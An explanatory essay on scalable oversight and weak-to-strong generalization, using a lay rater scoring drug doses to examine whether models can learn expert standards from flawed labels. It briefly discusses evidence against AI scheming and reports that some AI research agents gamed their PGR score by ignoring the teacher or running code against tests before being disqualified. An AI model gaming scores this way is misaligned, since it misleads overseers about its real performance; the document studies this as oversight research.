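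They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that the next system isn't scheming. Suppose the odds of scheming start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that they all rest on a mistaken assumption that would have made their results favourable whether or not the system was scheming, the chance of scheming is about 9%. A reviewer could check each paper, find nothing wrong and still be far too confident.

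Help that works elsewhere is less effective here. Debate can break the question into parts, but some parts still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods also cannot combine the parts well when their uncertainties are linked. Training on reviewers' approval would make the problem worse, because the mistakes that survive training tend to be those that reviewers miss. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company might release a dangerous system before anyone had found the error.

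Like Cotra, they propose testing new methods on tasks that only specialists can judge. Such experiments can show that a method works where there are experts to mark the results, but using it on alignment research means assuming that it also works where there are none. They also discuss training a model on related tasks that people can judge and relying on it to do equally well on the ones they can't.

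## Whether a model can learn the expert standard from raters who lack it

The rater may not need to recognise the correct dose if the model has already learned it. Before anyone rated its answers, the model was probably trained on dosing tables, pharmacology textbooks and arguments between specialists, so it may have learned to predict fairly well what a pharmacologist would call correct. The company would then only have to get the model to answer by that standard, and a lay rater's flawed ratings or a plain instruction might be enough.

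Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak supervisor doesn't have to teach a strong model anything new, only to draw out what it knows. This argument is the best reason to doubt that the rater's ignorance matters much. Similarly, a patient can get a good answer from a pharmacologist without being able to check it, if the pharmacologist understands the question and tries to answer it.

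The company can point the model to the expert standard by writing "answer as a pharmacologist would judge correct" in the prompt, though the effect depends on how the model interprets those words. It can also reward the answers that the rater marks as correct, but that reward depends only on the marks.

### When the instruction and the reward conflict

Suppose the company includes the instruction in every prompt and also has lay raters score the answers. On most questions, the answer that follows the instruction also earns the higher reward. But for patients with failing kidneys, the instruction calls for the half dose (answer B), while the usual dose (answer A) earns the higher reward.

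Training doesn't treat the instruction as a rule that the reward has to respect. The instruction is part of the prompt, so it affects which answers the model gives at first, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training that reached its optimum would give

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(A)}{P_{\text{after}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(A)}{P_{\text{before}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

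In the earlier example, the reward model scored A 1.4 higher than B. Suppose the model initially chooses A 50% of the time without the instruction and 10% of the time with it.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Chance of A with the instruction | Chance of A without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 99% | Over 99% |

With a strong penalty, the instruction keeps the model giving the correct dose most of the time, but with a weak one, the model almost always gives the answer that earns more reward. The starting percentages are invented. Real training rarely reaches its optimum, so a company that stops early would keep more of the instruction's benefit. An instruction that prevented the model from ever trying A would also keep it from learning A, because training can only reinforce answers that the model gives.

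Training like this could also change how the model responds to the instruction. If raters keep rewarding the usual dose after the words "as a pharmacologist would judge", the model learns to give that dose after those words. A user who later adds them to a question about failing kidneys would get the answer lay raters prefer.

The company could instead give the instruction to an AI judge and use the judge's scores as the reward. The reward would then match the instruction only as far as the judge could identify the correct dose, and GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly.

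### Whether a model's words refer

An instruction can work only if the model connects "the correct dose" with the right thing. Some philosophers doubt that a model's words refer to anything, because it has only ever processed text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the text has a history. They compare ants whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who sends the same sentence in a message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Although that sentence is all Luke has ever read about Peano, his word "Peano" refers to the man because its use traces back to him through other speakers.

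A model trained on the sentence Luke read would also have got the word from people who used it to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the model's word to refer to him, but they don't consider the case decisive. The model would have to belong to the community of speakers in the right way, and their main evidence that it does is that it seems to converse in ordinary ways.

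Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that history alone can't settle what a word refers to. The history of "water" involves oxygen as much as H₂O, since every sample of water contains oxygen, so something else has to explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Ostertag adds that Kripke requires a speaker to intend to use a word as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Ostertag grants that this second difficulty would disappear if Cappelen and Deutsch were right to reject Kripke's requirement.

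The oxygen objection seems sound against the simplest historical account. But it also applies to people's words, so it shows that the account is incomplete, not that models lack what the account leaves out.

The company can largely set this dispute aside, because people can refer to something and still be wrong about it, as Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about what Peano proved. If the model's phrase "the correct dose" refers to what pharmacologists mean by it, that gives the model nothing the rater didn't already have. Knowing more pharmacology would make the model more useful than the rater.

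### Concepts that don't match

A model might also use familiar words to mean something slightly different. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that this is possible but do not claim that it has happened. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to learn why people in a community are dying younger. It might identify a cause that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any of our other categories. Nobody could state a rule against harming people to a system that lacked the concept of harm, though Cappelen and Dever think people might find a suitably related concept that the system does have.

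In a more ordinary mismatch, the drug-dose model might have learned a concept closer to "the dose that official-looking sources print". This would match the correct dose for most patients but not for those with failing kidneys, and nobody would notice the difference from the model's answers about ordinary patients.

A reward can leave the same ambiguity. Cappelen and Dever's earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), describes SmartCredit, an imaginary system that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Its designers trained it to match the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. Lucie wants to know what makes her number a measure of creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the system's causal history, but that history seems to allow two answers. The number could stand for creditworthiness, because the assessors were trying to measure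 it, or for the score an assessor would give, because the designers trained the system to reproduce the assessors' scores, including the mistaken ones. A reward model's score could likewise stand for correctness or for the rater's approval, though on either interpretation it predicts what the rater would choose.

The pointer resolution problem is the difficulty of making a phrase or label refer to what its user cares about when the listener's concepts may not match hers. A customer who asks a pharmacist whether a remedy is "natural" often wants to know whether it is safe. A pharmacist who realises this can answer the more useful question, but only if he has a good idea of what makes a remedy safe.

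Systems tend to learn only the distinctions their training requires. If predicting text hardly ever depended on the difference between the printed dose and the right dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the model might have one concept covering both. No instruction from the company could then pick out the right dose until the model had learned more pharmacology.

Language models are relatively well placed to learn the expert standard, because predicting what people write involves working out what they mean. A model can write competently about vampires, so it can presumably distinguish what leaflets print from what pharmacologists recommend. But a model with many such concepts has to settle on one, and other material in the prompt may affect which.

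### Learning from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested whether flawed labels could draw out what a model knows. They used small models as stand-ins for human raters. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

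$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with true labels} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

For example, if the small model gets 60% right, and the large model gets 90% right when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, then PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions, which let it keep predictions that contradicted the labels.

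Results were much worse on predicting the preferences in ChatGPT's training data, the task most like the drug-dose rater's. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the confidence method didn't work there. PGR reached 30% to 40% when the researchers first trained the large model on the text of the answers, without the preferences, and then stopped its later training at the best moment, which they needed true labels to find.

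Another result from Burns and colleagues suggests that training a model on flawed labels can make its knowledge easier to extract. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read answers from the large model's internal activity. When trained on true labels, the probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time on a model that had first been trained on the weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The probe still needed true labels for its own training.

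The small models' mistakes were patterned, which is more realistic than adding random errors, but GPT-4 was probably not good at predicting them. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained on human writing may imitate people much more easily than it imitates small models. A lay rater's habit of choosing the familiar dose, for example, appears throughout the text that a model learns from. EleutherAI, a research group that reproduced the experiments, likewise notes that a student model could fit its training labels better by learning its supervisors' inaccuracies. Burns and colleagues suggested using schoolchildren as the weak supervisors but left this to later work.

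They also worried that the answers to their questions were too easy to draw out of GPT-4, because similar questions had probably appeared in its training text. This matters less for pharmacology, where the company wants what people have written down, than for knowledge that no human has written down.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

A student can do better than its teacher if the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that is right 60% of the time and a teacher that is right 70% of the time. After training on the teacher's labels, the student is right 75% of the time. The paper attributes such gains to complementary knowledge. A rater and a model that had both learned from the same leaflets could correct fewer of each other's mistakes.

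Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which mistakes pass from teacher to student in a simple mathematical setting. Let $e$ be the teacher's error. It has a part $e_1$ that the student is able to represent and a part $e_2$ that it isn't. If $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, then

$$\text{teacher's squared error} = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_2\|^2, \qquad \text{student's squared error} = A + \|e_1\|^2$$

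Suppose the teacher's squared error is 5, the sum of a large part of 4 and a small part of 1, and that $A$ is 2. If the student can't represent the large part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it can represent the large part but not the small one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. A teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much a student will benefit from its labels. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals.

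This is discouraging for the drug-dose rater, because "give everyone the usual dose" is a very easy mistake to represent. A student that could represent everything would copy all her mistakes. However, the result covers only linear learners, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, and it does not depend on their starting point. A language model starts with a lot of knowledge and may find the truth easier to learn than the mistake. Burns and colleagues saw signs that larger students had more trouble imitating a weak supervisor's errors.

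Later work also identifies patterned errors as the main obstacle. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak teachers and models trained on true labels, and cites theory predicting that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the data let students correct them. Confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the questions differ from those the teacher trained on. For example, the rater who trusted her leaflet was confidently wrong about an unusual patient.

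Using several weak teachers can help if one of them is good. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a method in which the strong model learns how much weight to give each teacher. The model usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. This wouldn't help if every rater remembered the same leaflet. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines three strategies for learning from biased labels and finds that none meets its criteria for success. One strategy mixes the weak labels with what the model learned earlier, but if both are biased, the result generally doesn't converge on the truth, however much data there is.

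None of this work shows how closely the simulated teachers resemble people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that research on faulty labels often assumes random errors because little is known about how real annotators go wrong. A more faithful simulation would have to start from studies of lay raters, but few of these have recorded which wrong answers people prefer to correct ones.

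### Methods that AI agents found

The highest reported PGR comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study in which AI agents did the research. The study used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

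One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, resembles Lang and Forré's proposal to work backwards from what a rater believed. It asks the student for its own opinion, estimates how reliable the teacher is on questions of that kind, and combines the two. Suppose the student is 80% sure of answer B, the teacher chooses A, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such questions. By Bayes's rule, the probability of B is

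$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

The method therefore trains the student on a label that still favours B. The method can correct the rater's mistake about kidneys if the model already favours the right dose and can estimate how often she is wrong. If the model favours the usual dose as well, her label only makes it more confident in that dose.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) but less well on programming (0.47). Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code.

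The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the detailed account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 seems not to have been tried at that scale. The researchers suspect that they elicited the larger model's opinions too crudely, by asking it to pick A or B without reasoning first.

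Again, a tiny model may be a poor substitute for a person. The chat task is also limited because its "true" labels record which answer was preferred. A model can therefore recover the whole gap by matching those preferences, whether or not the preferred answers were correct.

The search also depended on an answer key. The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a PGR score each time. Some of them cheated. One ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because it was usually right. Another ran programs against tests to check whether they were correct. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. A company without an answer key couldn't have run this search, and would have found it harder to spot the cheating.

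### Easy questions, or no labels at all

A company could avoid the rater's mistakes by not using her marks on hard questions. In easy-to-hard generalisation, people label only questions they can judge, and researchers hope that the model will apply the same standard to harder ones. For instance, the rater could mark questions about doses of two kilograms and leave questions about kidney patients to the model. By Friedl and colleagues' theorem on perfect training labels, even faultless marks on the easy questions wouldn't guarantee that the model applies the same standard to the hard ones.

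Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. One method, internal coherence maximisation, uses a model to search for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and can be predicted from one another. Another, contrast-consistent search, looks in the model's internal activity for a feature that takes opposite values when a claim is followed by "yes" and by "no". A feature that represents truth should do this, since a claim and its denial can't both be true. Fine-tuning on labels from internal coherence maximisation has matched fine-tuning on true labels for small training sets, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026).

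Canavan and colleagues suspected that the usual tests were too easy for such methods. In many of them, truth is the most noticeable difference between the statements, so a method that picks out the most noticeable difference will find truth. They built harder tests and tried a range of methods on them, using Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

In one test, a model had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a remark that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than two. The professor's remark is a fair substitute for the leaflet, since both are opinions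 from an apparent authority that the model could adopt instead of working out the answer.

Another test is closer to the instruction "as a pharmacologist would judge". The models read political statements and were prompted to classify them by either political leaning or factual correctness. Every method followed the prompt to classify by leaning. When the prompt was to classify by correctness, the labels still followed leaning, the more noticeable feature, more closely than truth, except with methods that combined many probes of one kind.

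Models since trained to follow instructions might well do better, and the models in this experiment answered without reasoning first. The smaller Llama model used here may also have lacked the information to classify many of the statements as true or false. The result still shows that naming a standard in a prompt doesn't ensure that a model's labels will follow it.

Easy-to-hard training gave mixed results. The easy questions asked which of two things was larger, and one hard task was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the available examples were safe, no other method scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Easy-to-hard training scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, so its success depended on the model as well as on the labels.

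The methods also gave nearly as much confidence to answers about political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as to answers about arithmetic, so a company couldn't use that confidence to decide which answers needed a pharmacologist. Combining several methods helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve any of these problems. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't show that those fail in the same way.

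### Confirming success without an expert

Calculating PGR requires true labels, both to score the student and to train the model it is compared with, so a company without them couldn't do it.

Li and Cai prove that, in their setting, unlimited unlabelled data can't always make up for a lack of true labels. They construct two situations in which everything a company can observe without true labels is the same, including the teachers' labels and the trained students' answers. Yet training a student on a certain teacher's labels makes it better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. Any procedure for telling which has happened will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. A limited number of true labels can be enough to tell the two situations apart, and the number needed depends on what remains ambiguous, not on the size of the student.

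For drug doses, pharmacologists can supply those labels. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of the questions concern patients with failing kidneys, and the model gets the dose wrong for all of them. If a pharmacologist checks ten answers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if the model is wrong on only one question in a thousand, the company needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Experts can find mistakes with fewer checks if someone can guess which patients the model is likely to get wrong.

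Where no expert can judge the answers, researchers have to use indirect evidence. They can check whether a model's answers are consistent, but a model that simulates the raters can also be perfectly consistent. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests in fields that do have experts, but these are indirect evidence too. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed estimating errors without labels as an open problem. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed in uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss.

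The same problem affects systems that improve by rewarding their own certainty or agreement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring feedback quality separately from the model's ability, because a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria gets worse. Some independent criteria, such as whether a program runs or a prediction comes true, don't require an expert to judge the answer. A patient's later blood tests could provide such a criterion for a drug dose, if somebody recorded them and linked them to the model's answer.
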